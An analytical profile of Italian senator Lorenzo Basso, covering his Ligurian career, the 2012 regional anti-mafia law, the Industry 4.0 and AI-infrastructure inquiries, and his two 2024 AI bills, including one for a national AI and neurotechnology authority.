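# Lorenzo Basso: his career and his work on digital and AI policy in the Italian parliament

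## Training, work and the route to parliament

Lorenzo Basso, born in Genoa on 19 February 1976, is a politician in the Democratic Party (PD), Italy's main centre-left party. He sat in the Chamber of Deputies from March 2013 to March 2018 and has sat in the Senate since 13 October 2022. Before entering parliament, he spent ten years on a district council in Genoa and almost five on the regional council of Liguria, the coastal region around the city. He also led the PD in Liguria. He is vice-chair of the Senate committee whose many responsibilities include technological innovation, as BizJournal Liguria reported when he took up the post.

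### How the Italian parliament makes law

The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate have equal powers over legislation. A bill can start in either house and becomes law only when both have approved the same text. If the second house changes anything, the bill returns to the first, and it can go back and forth until the two agree. In March 2025 the Chamber gave final approval to a law compensating the victims of infrastructure collapses by passing the Senate's text unchanged, as Basso pointed out in a statement printed in BizJournal Liguria's *Approvata la legge che risarcisce le vittime dei cedimenti infrastrutturali* (2025). Nearly all bills still pending at the end of a legislature (the term between two general elections, five years at most) lapse.

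Most of the detailed work happens in standing committees, small groups of members that each cover a fixed field. In the usual procedure, a committee discusses a bill, votes on amendments and sends a text to the full house, which debates it and votes. This can be slow, as the minutes in the Senato della Repubblica's *7ª Commissione permanente* (2025) show. In September 2025 the committee for culture, education and research returned to a bill on how universities recruit their staff, but adjourned it again because a smaller working group had studied the amendments in depth without yet drawing up a final text. Parties hold committee seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the house, so the governing majority normally wins the votes there too. Basso, an opposition senator since 2022, can present as many bills and amendments as he likes, but he needs votes from the majority to pass them.

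### Degree and occupation

People commonly call Basso an engineer. The Senato della Repubblica's *Senators by profession* lists him on one page as one of ten senators under "Administrator or manager" and on another as one of 25 under "Entrepreneur". Senators may declare more than one profession, according to a note in the Senate's *Statistiche*, and at least two of his colleagues appear under the same two headings. The summary table in *Statistiche* counts one engineer in the Senate but gives no name, so it does not show whether Basso has declared that profession as well.

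None of these entries gives a degree, a university, an employer or a date. The programme for a business event in Genoa, DIH Liguria's *Valutazione dell'impatto economico dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, is slightly more specific about his work and describes him as a senator and "high-tech entrepreneur". DIH Liguria is a regional body that promotes digital technology in companies. The programme gives no year, but its date, Friday 30 January, fits 2026. Basso was to open the talks by explaining how artificial intelligence works, from the data and the training of models to the limits of what they "understand", and by separating real abilities from marketing. The programme is fair evidence of how he presents himself to managers, but weaker evidence of his training, because organisers usually take labels like "high-tech entrepreneur" from the speaker.

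The Senate's lists are the source for "entrepreneur" and "manager", and an event programme is the source for "high-tech". Basso is also commonly described as an engineer, but none of these documents mentions an engineering qualification.

### From district council to party secretary

Basso entered politics at 19. From 1995 to 2005 he sat on the council of Genoa's Centre-West district, and later became its vice-president. According to his party, he worked on employment, the environment, quality of life and innovation during those years. In June 2008 he joined the regional council of Liguria. There was no regional election that year, so he presumably replaced a councillor who had left.

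The PD primary of October 2009 made Basso known across the region. The party had been formed two years earlier by a merger of the Democrats of the Left, who descended mainly from the Italian Communist Party, and the Margherita, a centrist party with a strong Catholic component. Basso came from the Margherita. The PD was to choose its national and regional secretaries on the same day. The statute of the Partito Democratico della Liguria (2008) gives both registered members and ordinary PD voters the right to elect the regional secretary directly, so a candidate has to reach well beyond the party's activists.

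Basso supported Pier Luigi Bersani, a former minister, for national secretary. In July l'Unità (2009), a daily close to the party, named Basso as the likeliest regional candidate from Bersani's camp. The outgoing national secretary, Dario Franceschini, wanted a famous opponent for that camp's candidate and had in mind Sergio Cofferati, who had led Italy's largest trade union and been mayor of Bologna. Cofferati had just won a seat in the European Parliament and seemed unwilling to take time away from it, but he eventually ran.

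Accounts differ on who backed him. Blitz Quotidiano's *Genova, Cofferati dopo l'Europarlamento punta alla segretaria ligure del Pd* reports that Bersani's wing proposed Cofferati, upsetting the plans of Basso, a "young lion", and that the mayor of Genoa, Marta Vincenzi, was a third contender. L'Unità's version is much more likely. Bersani came to Genoa at the end of August and said that people should do one job at a time, a remark aimed at Cofferati's candidacy that Zegarelli (2009) reported from the party festival. He would hardly have said that about a candidate his own wing had proposed.

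Basso won on 25 October with 44,021 votes, according to press counts. He beat one of the best-known figures of the Italian left, though he benefited from strong support for Bersani's camp. Bersani took nearly every region that day, and candidates from his camp won Campania with 60 per cent, Calabria with over 75 and Molise with 56, according to results in l'Unità (2009) two days later. Five other regions needed a run-off.

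The following spring Basso kept his seat on the regional council, standing in the Genoa district. Blitz Quotidiano's *Elezioni regionali Liguria Burlando Biasotti* reported that the centre-left held Liguria with 52.1 per cent of the vote. The centre-right controlled Lombardy, Veneto and Piedmont. Basso was now both a councillor in the governing majority and the leader of its main party.

In February 2012, the centre-left held a primary to pick its candidate for mayor of Genoa. Both PD candidates, Vincenzi and the senator Roberta Pinotti, lost to an independent, Marco Doria. Basso, who had been the party's regional secretary for more than two years, offered his resignation the next day. He told the news agency ANSA that it was wrong to dramatise the result but also wrong to pretend the party had no problems, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Primarie di Genova, si dimette il segretario provinciale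 del Pd*. The regional executive unanimously rejected his resignation. By then he was blunter, and blamed a ruling class that had run the city for over thirty years and candidates chosen by ten notables behind closed doors, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Primarie Genova, Pd respinge dimissioni del segretario Lorenzo Basso*.

### The anti-mafia law of 2012

Basso's main legislation in the region was Liguria's first anti-mafia law. The original bill, *Iniziative regionali per la prevenzione del crimine organizzato e mafioso*, by Basso, Miceli and colleagues, started from the national government's recent decision to dissolve the town council of Bordighera, near the French border, over mafia infiltration. It was only the second such case in northern Italy. The bill's preface describes how the 'ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, used Liguria's ports for drug traffic and its coast for laundering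 money, with France nearby. The sponsors wrote that this criminality "shoots little" and so stayed out of the crime pages while it moved into construction, waste disposal and public contracts. They counted 39 confiscated properties and companies in the region at the end of 2010.

Policing and prosecution belong to the Italian state, so a region can act only around them. The law that came out, Regione Liguria's *Iniziative regionali per la prevenzione del crimine organizzato e mafioso* (2012), does so in several ways:

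- The region acts as a single contracting authority, a central office that handles public tenders, to make it harder for criminal groups to put pressure on public administrations.
- Municipalities that receive confiscated property get advice and grants to restore it and put it to social use. One regional fund pays off mortgages still attached to such property, and another guarantees loans to whoever takes it over.
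- A regional foundation for crime victims sets aside money for victims of the mafia. Schools and universities can get support for courses, research and teacher training.
- The region must join mafia trials as a civil party, that is, as an injured party alongside the prosecution, when the facts took place in Liguria and a court has ordered a trial.
- Five independent experts form an observatory, which studies organised crime in the region and reports every year. A wider "Legality Table" of unions, business associations, port authorities and others meets at least once a year to discuss the report.

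Basso was only partly responsible for drafting this law. His name comes first on the bill, but six other councillors signed it, and the sponsors acknowledge in the preface that it follows a Lombard law of February 2011 and a bill then before the council of Emilia-Romagna, down to the legal vocabulary. They wanted regions to have similar rules so that the mafias would not settle where the rules were softest. The council then reworked the bill, moving the analysis of organised crime from the Legality Table, a large body of interest groups, to the independent observatory. The final law's two funds for confiscated property are also absent from the bill's article on the subject.

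The council passed the law unanimously in February 2012, and it carries the number 7 and the date 5 March 2012. (Some biographical notes give 29 February 2021 as the day of approval. There was no such day.)

The Legality Table, which is supposed to meet every year under the law, was due to hold its first meeting on 19 February 2016, according to BizJournal Liguria's *Tavolo della legalità, primo incontro il 19 febbraio a Genova* (2016). That was nearly four years late, and Basso's own side governed the region for more than three of those years. Later councils replaced the article on mafia trials in 2017, through Regione Liguria's *Legge regionale 8 febbraio 2017, n. 3* (2017), and the Commissione Antimafia regionale della Liguria (2026) refers to a new regional law on confiscated property.

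Basso also tried to influence national legislation from the regional council. The Italian constitution lets regional councils propose bills to parliament, and *Norme contro la pubblicità dei giochi con corresponsione di premi in denaro* (Basso and Donzella, 2012) was a bill of this kind against advertising gambling for money. A council committee unanimously approved the text in April 2012. Ten months later, Basso stood for parliament.

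### Two elections and the years between

Basso entered the Chamber at the general election of February 2013, for the PD in the constituency of Liguria. The electoral system was proportional with a majority bonus (Camera dei deputati, *Luca d'Alessandro*). Voters chose a party, not a candidate, and each party filled the seats it won in a constituency from its list in the printed order, so a candidate's chances depended largely on how high the party had placed him. The bonus gave the coalition with the most votes nationally at least 340 of the 630 seats. In 2013 that was the centre-left under Bersani, with a little under 30 per cent of the vote, and the bonus brought in many PD candidates who would not have been elected under a purely proportional system. Basso gave up his regional seat on 18 March, three days after the new Chamber first met.

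His term ended in March 2018, and he held no seat in the legislature that followed. The Senate's lists support this, since he appears in neither *Senators Confirmed from the Previous Legislature* nor *Senators Previously Serving in the Chamber of Deputies*, which covers those who moved from one house to the other in 2022. His occupation over those four and a half years is harder to establish. The Senate describes him as an "Entrepreneur" and "Administrator or manager" but gives no dates, so he may have done this work before 2013, between 2018 and 2022, or since 2022.

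He returned to parliament at the September 2022 election, this time as a senator. A constitutional reform had cut the Chamber from 630 seats to 400 and the elected Senate from 315 to 200, so parties had far fewer seats to offer candidates. The electoral system had changed too. About three eighths of the seats now go to single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and nearly all the rest go to party lists in proportion to their votes. The encyclopedia article *Senate of Italy* explains that both appear on a single ballot paper, with each local candidate printed next to the lists that support them. The lists are short and voters can read the names on them, but they still cannot change the order. Basso's constituency was Liguria–01, but that label alone does not show whether he won as a single-member candidate or from the PD's list. In either case, the parties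 had decided who would stand and where.

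## Committee posts and two inquiries into digital technology

Basso is vice-chair of the Senate's 8th Committee, which covers the environment, energy, public works, communications and technological innovation. On his appointment, he told BizJournal Liguria that the opposition parties had jointly chosen him for the post. He also promised to push for Liguria's infrastructure, maritime economy and high-tech firms. The other vice-chair, Gianni Rosa, belongs to Fratelli d'Italia, the party of prime minister Giorgia Meloni. The chair, Claudio Fazzone, belongs to Forza Italia, a partner in Meloni's coalition.

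Basso was vice-chair by 29 November 2023, when he chaired the hearing recorded in Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 3* (2023). He still held the post on 17 February 2026, according to the membership list in Senato della Repubblica's *Tecnologie digitali e IA per le infrastrutture italiane* (2026). Twelve of the 21 senators on that list belong to groups that support the government, and three belong to the PD. A vice-chair runs the meeting when the chair is away but has one vote, like every other member.

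In the Chamber, Basso's committee work was on industry. He took part in an inquiry by the Committee for Productive Activities, Commerce and Tourism, which deals with industrial policy. He also raised local problems, including in a question to the minister for economic development about Piaggio Aero, an aircraft maker with 540 employees at Genoa Sestri Ponente and 750 at Finale Ligure, further west along the coast. In the question's opening lines, published in AVIONEWS's *Interrogazione su Piaggio Aero Industries*, he called the company a fundamental part of Ligurian and national industry. A deputy can ask a parliamentary question without a vote or allies, and it can get a minister to state a position on a factory, but it doesn't change the law or commit money.

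### How a fact-finding inquiry runs

A committee opens a fact-finding inquiry by majority vote, and in the Senate it must also get authorisation. The 8th Committee proposed its inquiry into digital technology on 5 September 2023 and had authorisation eight days later. During an inquiry, the committee invites witnesses and collects written submissions, but it has none of the judicial powers of a parliamentary commission of inquiry. At the end, a rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, drafts a report. The committee debates it, votes on it and sends it to the president of the house for publication.

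Both inquiries in which Basso took part ended in a unanimous vote. Unanimity is much easier to reach on an inquiry's final report than on a bill, because the report does not bind the government and voting for it does not commit members to any spending.

The two inquiries ran at very different speeds. The Chamber committee opened its inquiry on 2 February 2016 and approved the report on 30 June, less than five months later. The Senate committee took more than 29 months. It held its last hearing on 28 May 2024 but did not begin examining the draft report until 22 July 2025, the date of the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 14* (2025). After another sitting in August, it left the text until February 2026, when Italy's AI law was almost five months old.

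### The Industry 4.0 inquiry

Industry 4.0 is the use of connected sensors, data, robots and software throughout manufacturing. The deputies had good reason to look into it, because output per hour worked had grown by 0.3 per cent a year in Italy between 1995 and 2015, against 1.1 per cent in the euro area (Camera dei deputati, *Indagine conoscitiva su «Industria 4.0»*, 2016). Yet Italy accounted for over 15 per cent of the euro area's manufacturing, second only to Germany. The trade union CGIL told the committee that only 13 per cent of Italian companies used the "internet of things", meaning machines and other objects that exchange data over a network.

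In 13 sittings the committee heard 36 witnesses, among them three ministers, officials from Germany and Japan, the main unions, IBM, Microsoft and several consultancies. Delegations also visited sites using the technology, including Porsche's engine assembly line in Stuttgart, where networked machines help workers check that they are fitting the right component. Porsche keeps the data for at least ten years and uses it to predict errors.

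The committee built its proposals on five "pillars":

- Governance: a steering group (*cabina di regia*) under the prime minister's office and the ministry for economic development would bring together other ministries, regions, companies, unions and scientists. The committee took Germany's equivalent body as a model but wanted something leaner.
- Infrastructure: the country needed fast broadband, 5G, smart electricity grids and digital public offices. It also needed "digital innovation hubs", where small firms could work alongside researchers, start-ups and investors. The government was already aiming to give 85 per cent of the population a connection of at least 100 megabits per second by 2020. The committee called this a starting point and asked for early coverage of industrial areas, even thinly populated ones.
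- Skills: short courses would go first to young people outside work and education and to workers whose jobs were becoming obsolete. Managers of small firms would come next, and changes to schooling would take longest. Italy's higher technical institutes had only 6,400 students, far too few in the committee's view.
- Research: the committee wanted good universities throughout the country and a few large centres of international standing, on the pattern of CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva.
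- Open standards: machines and software from different makers should be able to exchange data under rules that any company can use.

The case for open standards rested on Italy's lack of a technology company large enough to set the rules for everyone else. A foreign company that controlled the platform through which manufacturers reached their customers could impose its own standards on them and take a growing share of the value they produced. A small supplier would then find it costly to leave. ANCE's *Rivoluzione Industriale 4.0* (2016), a summary by the national builders' association, also gives open standards and interoperability as the basis of the fifth pillar.

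The committee acknowledged that its witnesses disagreed about jobs, though they agreed that staying out of Industry 4.0 would harm employment. Several expected the leading countries to gain jobs while they built the new platforms and data systems. Even in those countries, some people would lose their work permanently because not everyone could learn the new skills. The outlook over 20 or 30 years was more doubtful because, the committee reasoned, machines in the previous industrial revolution had worked alongside people and made them more productive, whereas some of the new ones would replace them. It therefore listed job creation as an opportunity and a large structural loss of jobs as a threat. The committee also expected "cognitive systems" to replace many skilled professionals who interpret data and make diagnoses, and it recommended financial support, ideally with retraining, for people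 who lost their income to automation.

The evidence on Basso's role in the inquiry comes from his own accounts. Basso (2023), in *Produzione intelligente*, recalled presenting it at the Chamber on 6 July 2016 with Guglielmo Epifani, the committee's chair and a former leader of CGIL. In Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 12* (2024), the transcript of a later hearing, he linked it instead with Alberto Bombassei, an industrialist who was then a fellow deputy. He was clearly one of the inquiry's public faces, but he does not claim in either account to have proposed it or written its report. He also told the senators that it was the first measure in that legislature to win a unanimous vote in parliament. This is an overstatement, since the vote took place in a single committee of one house.

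The government launched its national Industry 4.0 plan in September 2016. Over the following years, the committee got several things it had asked for: a steering group, digital innovation hubs, and incentives for investment in digital equipment. Basso later counted all of these among the achievements of the period. The inquiry may have helped build agreement among the parties, but it did not necessarily produce these measures, because ministers were already moving in the same direction. Carlo Calenda, the minister who launched the plan, had been one of the witnesses, and the committee noted in its report that the government broadly shared its aims. On broadband and digital public services, the deputies were largely endorsing strategies the government had adopted in March 2015.

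### Basso's review in 2023

Seven years to the day after presenting the inquiry, Basso, by then an opposition senator, returned to the Chamber's offices to assess what had come of it. In his slides, he acknowledged a better understanding of digital technology, a greater willingness to invest and the importance of the incentives. He also welcomed the early national coordination and the new networks of innovation hubs and "competence centres", which bring universities and companies together.

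He complained that national coordination had since disappeared, that the measures kept changing and that the incentives were shrinking. He saw imbalances between regions and between large and small firms. He also objected to an "interconnection constraint", presumably the rule that a machine qualifies for tax relief only once the company has connected it to its systems.

These are slide headings, so they are hard to test one by one, but some of them are related. A company planning a new production line over several years needs to know what tax relief it will get at the end. If the rules change every year, the incentive is much weaker, even when the amounts stay the same.

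Basso then accused Meloni's government, which had been in office for less than nine months, of competing only on low costs and low wages. His own party, the PD, had been in government for about five of the seven years under review, so it probably shares some of the blame for the lost coordination and the shifting measures. He proposed a new industrial policy with "substantial and constant" measures, to be worked out through wide consultation, much as in 2016.

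### Artificial intelligence in roads, railways and ports

Two months later the 8th Committee voted for the inquiry into digital technology and AI in transport infrastructure. Basso's role in this inquiry is well documented, unlike in the previous one. The Senato della Repubblica names him as rapporteur on the front page of the final report, and he signed the preface as the inquiry's promoter. Fazzone, the chair, thanked him for proposing and preparing the draft. Basso also chaired hearings in February and March 2024. The last of these is recorded in the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 9* (2024), and Fazzone took over as chair partway through it.

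He reused much of the method of the 2016 inquiry. Giorgio Metta of the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa and Josef Nierling of Porsche Consulting testified in both inquiries. Both reports end with a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, followed by proposals.

On 14 August 2018 the Morandi bridge in Genoa, Basso's home city, collapsed and killed 43 people. Basso wrote in the preface that nobody should use the tragedy to support an argument or justify a programme, but that it had made the need to monitor existing structures impossible to ignore. Italy has about two million such structures, according to estimates given to the committee, and there is no uniform record of them all. Many of the reinforced concrete ones date from the 1950s and 1960s and are reaching the end of their working lives. Witnesses told the committee that the country had neither the money nor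 the staff to monitor every road and railway structure by traditional means.

Predictive maintenance is meant to make better use of the few engineers available. Operators normally repair a bridge at fixed intervals or after someone has found damage. With predictive maintenance, sensors measure vibration, deformation and tilt, and software learns from past readings what is normal. When new readings are abnormal, the software warns engineers, who can inspect the bridge before a fault becomes dangerous.

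A digital twin is a computer model of a particular structure, such as a bridge, that updates continuously using data from the structure. An ordinary design model does not update this way, so it shows the structure as planned rather than in its current condition. Engineers can use a digital twin to simulate an earthquake, a flood or heavier traffic and see where the structure would be weakest.

The report's clearest case is the San Giorgio bridge, which replaced the Morandi. Two robots inspect it with cameras and software that picks out critical areas. An automated arm 13 metres long takes pictures of the structure. Engineers can use these to model how wear develops and how traffic and the local climate affect it. Metta described the system to the committee on 26 October 2023. The technology works on a real bridge, but San Giorgio opened only in 2020, and monitoring a new bridge is much easier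 than dealing with thousands of old viaducts.

The committee relied heavily on people who build, sell or operate such systems. Its source for the statement that machine learning significantly reduces maintenance costs was a submission from TTS Italia, an association that promotes transport technology. It cited the consultancy Accenture and an association of technology companies for some of the benefits of digital twins. These witnesses may well be right, but few of them had any reason to say that sensors were a poor use of public money. The committee did list obstacles: public bodies lack staff with digital skills, their systems often cannot exchange data, and more connected equipment means more exposure to cyberattacks. Its testimony on AI was also 21 to 28 months old by the final vote, which is a long time in this field.

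### Basso's questions to Urso

Adolfo Urso, the minister for enterprise, testified on 14 May 2024, mostly about AI policy in general. He described research centres in Genoa, Bologna, Turin and Pavia and over a billion euros of public venture capital for AI companies. Basso replied that he hoped the inquiry would create a "common culture" in parliament and a view of the subject that would outlast individual governments, as he believed the Industry 4.0 inquiry had done.

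He then asked for the government's AI bill to come to the 8th Committee, so that senators could discuss it alongside the bills that members of both sides had already presented. He also asked what the committee and parliament could do to help renew bridges, viaducts and tunnels with mature technology. He wanted to avoid the endless roadworks that Liguria was suffering.

Rosa, who was chairing, remarked that the government's bill had still not appeared. Urso promised to take up the request "as far as possible" and offered a firmer commitment on a separate bill about new technologies. He did not answer Basso's question about bridges, perhaps because the matter belonged largely to another ministry, and spoke instead about microchips, solar panels and wind power. Edoardo Rixi, deputy minister for infrastructure and transport and the more obvious witness on the subject, appeared two weeks later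 at the final hearing (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico n. 13*, 2024).

### The four proposals and what became of them

The committee's first proposal is a special plan for bridges, viaducts, tunnels and overpasses. ANSFISA, the national agency for rail and road safety, would rank them by structural risk and by their importance to the economy and to local people. The Politecnico di Milano, a technical university, has already done something similar for 500 bridges in Lombardy, weighing the risk of each against the economic cost of closing it. Under the national plan, the highest-ranked structures would get sensors, a digital twin, or a partial or complete rebuild. Builders would make components off site where possible, to keep roads open.

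A new fund would pay for the work, and its size would depend on the ranking. This order makes some sense, because nobody can estimate the cost of the repairs before knowing which structures need them. It also allowed every party to support the plan without agreeing on a sum.

For freight, the committee also proposes "augmented logistics", with more automation, better training and "smart roads" that exchange information with vehicles. It also wants a national "data space" for mobility, infrastructure and logistics, where public bodies and companies would share data under common technical rules. According to ANCE's *l'8ª Commissione permanente al Senato promuove la realizzazione di un Data Space* (2026), a national body would coordinate the data space, with a public-private partnership and pilot projects in the main cities. ANCE, the builders' association, had testified in both inquiries and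 would like similar platforms for construction as a whole.

The last proposal is to connect ports, railways and road haulage digitally, ahead of an EU regulation on electronic freight information. This would extend work Italy had already started, whereas the ranking of bridges and the fund would be new. Italy had set aside 250 million euros from its EU-backed recovery plan for digital logistics, and all its port authorities had basic digital services for port users.

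Basso presented the report in the Senate on 23 April 2026, after 13 hearings, evidence from 44 bodies and 28 documents, according to Landolfi in *Infrastructure, the digital game from planning to decommissioning. 'Now run'*. Rixi agreed with its diagnosis, saying that Italy had built its network in another era, with shapes that make repairs difficult today, and that nobody could manage all of it "in an analogue way". He backed predictive maintenance and advanced control centres and warned of frequent cyberattacks. Landolfi does not report him promising a fund, a ranking or a bill, and describes the four proposals as broad lines that still need concrete acts. The committee had counted the recovery plan's money among its main opportunities, but the deadline for the plan's projects was four months away.

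## The two AI bills he presented

In 2024 Basso presented two bills on artificial intelligence. S. 1066, of 12 March, would put public money into AI companies and into training workers. S. 1245, of 25 September, would create a national authority to supervise AI and "neurotechnologies", electronic devices that record or stimulate activity in the brain. Neither has become law.

### How far an opposition bill can go

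The majority on a committee decides whether to spend time on an opposition bill, but such a bill can be useful without passing. If the committee takes it up, the sponsor gets hearings and puts evidence on record. The sponsor can also reuse the bill's articles as amendments when the government introduces its own bill, which is much more likely to reach a vote.

S. 1066 started well. The 8th Committee took it up on 3 April 2024, three weeks after Basso had presented it, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Norme per lo sviluppo e l'adozione di tecnologie di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). Basso was joint rapporteur with Fazzone, the committee's chair and a member of the governing coalition. The bill was also under a fast procedure, the *sede redigente*, in which the committee settles the articles and the full Senate casts only a final vote. Senators can cancel this procedure if enough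 of them ask, and by 23 April they had done so for two other bills on the committee's agenda but not for Basso's.

The committee heard eleven witnesses over three days, for just over two hours in total. They included two technology associations, the chief executive of the news agency ANSA, the data protection authority and the priest Paolo Benanti, who chaired a commission on AI and journalism. Basso, who had presented the bill and chaired the hearings, summed up by telling the committee that the witnesses were broadly in favour, above all of the measures on training.

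The committee then gave senators until 16 May to present amendments. Four days after that deadline, the government sent the Senate its own AI bill, S. 1146, which Fazzone had told the committee in April was coming. Basso had asked Urso for a joint discussion, but the minutes in Senato della Repubblica's *Commissioni 8ª e 10ª riunite* (2024) show that the 8th and 10th Committees had only the government's text before them when they debated amendments that November. S. 1066 seems to have got no further than the call for amendments. Its training money was for 2024 to 2026, so it would need new dates to pass now. It will lapse with the legislature, in 2027 at the latest.

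### S. 1066: funds, trials and labels

Basso's co-signatories were the PD senators Nicita, Misiani and Marco Meloni. Their introduction presents AI as an answer to an ageing workforce and weak productivity. They write that Italy will lose almost 3.7 million jobs between 2023 and 2040, along with about 268 billion euros of output at current productivity. They add that it lacks 3.7 million workers with basic digital skills and needs 137,000 more students on computing degrees. They give no source for these figures. They also write that productivity has been falling constantly for more than thirty years, whereas the Industry 4.0 inquiry had found very slow growth.

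Most of the bill is about money:

| Fund | Yearly amount | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | €300 million, 2024–2028 | €1.5 billion |
| "Natural intelligence" (training) | €400 million, 2024–2026 | €1.2 billion |
| Patents | €10 million in 2024, then €20 million in 2025 and 2026 | €50 million |

The first fund would support research and investment in AI. Public and private bodies could both apply, with no share set aside for universities. The second fund would pay for certified courses and for the hours employees spend on them, including social security contributions. This matters to small firms, which may be able to afford a course but not to pay an employee who is away from work. The patent fund would help small companies with an Italian patent on an AI invention to register it abroad.

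The senators had not identified where the 2.75 billion euros would come from. Their bill would oblige the government to cut other spending by 30 June 2024, less than four months after they presented it. If the cuts fell short, the government would have to raise the rest by fighting tax evasion and reducing environmentally harmful subsidies. The article on training requires savings over five years for a fund that lasts three. An opposition party can easily propose this kind of clause because it will not have to choose the cuts.

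The bill would also let companies test AI products under lighter rules for up to 18 months, extendable by 12. They would need less capital and get permits faster, but there would be limits on what they could do. The trials could cover eleven sectors, from manufacturing and health to public administration and national security. The bill offers little else for public offices. They could apply to the main fund, but the bill contains no rules on how they should use AI in their decisions.

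Two articles deal with AI-generated content. One would require publishers to put a visible notice at the beginning and end of any editorial content produced "in whole or in part" by AI. A newspaper would need both notices on a news story even if the reporter had used a chatbot for only one paragraph. The other article would require consent for digital copies of a person's face or voice, with exceptions for news, documentaries and satire. Heirs would hold the right for 50 years after the person's death. Anyone who broke the rule for profit would face damages and a fine of 500 to 1,500 euros, which is very little for a company selling fake recordings of a singer. The article also defines "musical artist", but none of its rules use the definition, so the senators probably adapted it from another text.

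### S. 1245: an authority in Genoa

Basso's bill for the authority had 36 co-signatories, including Francesco Boccia, the leader of the PD's senators, and Dario Franceschini, whose camp Basso had opposed in 2009. The bill was clearly party policy as well as Basso's own project.

Basso, Boccia and colleagues (2024), in *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie*, give several reasons for putting AI and neurotechnology under one authority. They write that neuroscience and AI are converging, and that brain-computer interfaces already let people control computers and other electronic devices with their thoughts. They weaken the argument for convergence by observing that AI inspired by neuroscience now achieves remarkable results while depending less on traditional neuroscience, which sounds more like two fields moving apart. Their better reason is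 that someone could misuse a device that reads thoughts to manipulate a person's decisions. Such a device relies on software to interpret the signals, so a regulator would need to understand both fields.

The authority would apply the EU AI Act to AI, but for neurotechnologies the senators could cite only OECD recommendations and a report for the Council of Europe's bioethics committee. The senators would still make the authority responsible for protecting "the integrity of the human brain", without setting a standard for it to use.

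Their definition of AI is also out of date. It follows the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, and covers software built with any technique on a list that includes Bayesian statistics and search methods. The final Act, already in force when they presented the bill, defines AI by a system's autonomy and its ability to infer outputs from its inputs. The Italian authority could have ended up supervising ordinary statistical programs that the European rules don't cover.

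A president and two other members would run the authority. The prime minister's office would publish a call for candidates and draw three names by lot from the list of applicants. The cabinet would confirm the three, and the President of the Republic would appoint them for a single five-year term. People who had held elected office in the previous five years could not serve, nor could former members of other independent authorities or anyone with a conflict of interest from a recent post in a regulated company. For three years after leaving, members could not work for companies that the authority had investigated or placed under specific measures.

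Drawing lots makes it hard for a government to install its friends, but it also gives the best applicant on the list no better chance than the weakest. The bill requires proven competence and gender balance, but does not specify who checks competence before the draw or how drawing three people at random would ensure gender balance.

The authority could demand documents, carry out inspections, hear complaints, order a company to stop a practice and take temporary measures in urgent cases. It could also impose fines, though the bill sets no minimum or maximum. The money would go to a fund for improving public digital systems, so the authority would not benefit from the fines. It would also oversee automated decisions in public administration and could set up a national register of the algorithms used there. S. 1066 has nothing comparable.

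It would start with 50 permanent staff and could grow to 100. The senators put its cost at 10 million euros in 2025 and 15 million a year afterwards, to be paid by online service companies with a turnover above 50 million. Each would contribute 0.035 per cent of its turnover, so a company with a turnover of 100 million would pay 35,000 euros. Raising 15 million at that rate would require a combined turnover of about 43 billion euros. The bill does not specify whether turnover means sales in Italy or worldwide. If it means worldwide sales, one of the largest American platforms could cover the whole budget.

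Such a levy would free the authority from bargaining with the treasury every year. If the board stopped functioning, the cabinet could dismiss it, but only with the support of two thirds of the relevant parliamentary committees. The authority would be based in Genoa, though the introduction gives no reason for this choice.

S. 1245 does not seem to have had its own committee debate. Basso proposed the same authority again in November 2024, in an amendment to the government's bill.

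### One authority or two agencies

The EU AI Act requires every member state to have a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside organisations that test AI systems, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market and acts against those that break the rules. One body can do both jobs, but the Italian government had chosen two existing agencies. It made AgID, the agency for digital affairs, the notifying authority and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, the market surveillance authority, as Rabitti and Bassan (2025) explain in *L'applicazione dell'AI Act in Italia e la tutela del consumatore*.

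The Act requires these authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. States may otherwise choose any kind of public body (Delle Cave, 2024). The data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2024), read the independence requirement more strictly. In a letter that March, it linked independence to the "constitutional" character of the European rules and, according to Legge Zero's *IA*, claimed a role for itself in applying them.

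The dispute is largely about what "independent" means. Italy's independent authorities, such as the one for data protection, stand outside the government, while AgID and ACN answer to the prime minister's office. The government nevertheless called them "two independent authorities" in its impact analysis, Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). Basso's side was careless too, listing ACN as an "authority" in S. 1245, a bill whose whole point was that ACN is not one.

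In the same analysis, the government argued that existing bodies already had the necessary expertise, particularly in specialised fields like cybersecurity, and that its solution was proportionate to what the Act required. Using existing bodies was also quicker, since Basso's authority would have had to write its regulations and recruit by public competition. The Act's rules on governance applied from August 2025, less than a year after he presented S. 1245, and the government's own law came about seven weeks late. When il Giornale later asked why the government had picked these two agencies, a government representative called it "a political choice".

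Basso told the committees in November 2024 that both agencies worked well in their own fields, but that AI needed a dedicated body to bring together skills from many areas. In the bill, he and his colleagues also stressed that the authority should be protected from political influence, and compared it with the privacy and anti-corruption authorities. Digital rights groups made much the same case. Hermes Center (2024) called for a single independent authority so that oversight would not be split among several bodies, and the groups proposed this again in Hermes Center's *Proposta per Autorità AI Nazionale* (2025).

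European law did not oblige Italy to create a new authority, so Basso's proposal for one has to be judged on its merits. His argument is strongest when the state itself uses AI. If a ministry used faulty software to decide who gets a benefit, ACN would have to investigate another part of the government it answers to. The argument is weaker for private companies, because ministers usually have less reason to interfere in an investigation.

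A company might rank job applications using software that is classed as high-risk under the AI Act. A rejected applicant might suspect that the software marks women down.

Under the government's design, ACN would investigate and could impose penalties. AgID would have little to do, because the maker of such software normally checks it without an outside testing organisation. The data protection authority would deal with misuse of the applicant's personal data, since the law leaves its powers intact (Senato della Repubblica, 2025, floor record).

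Under Basso's design, the applicant would complain to the new authority, which could inspect the software and order the company to stop using it. The data protection authority would keep its own powers but would have to cooperate, so the applicant might still deal with two public bodies. The main difference is that the new authority, rather than ACN, would examine the software. ACN specialises in protecting systems from attack, which is of limited help in finding out whether a system discriminates. S. 1245 would require the new authority to hire people who know about fundamental rights and the social sciences as well as computing, but they would be part of a staff of 50 covering all of AI and neurotechnology.

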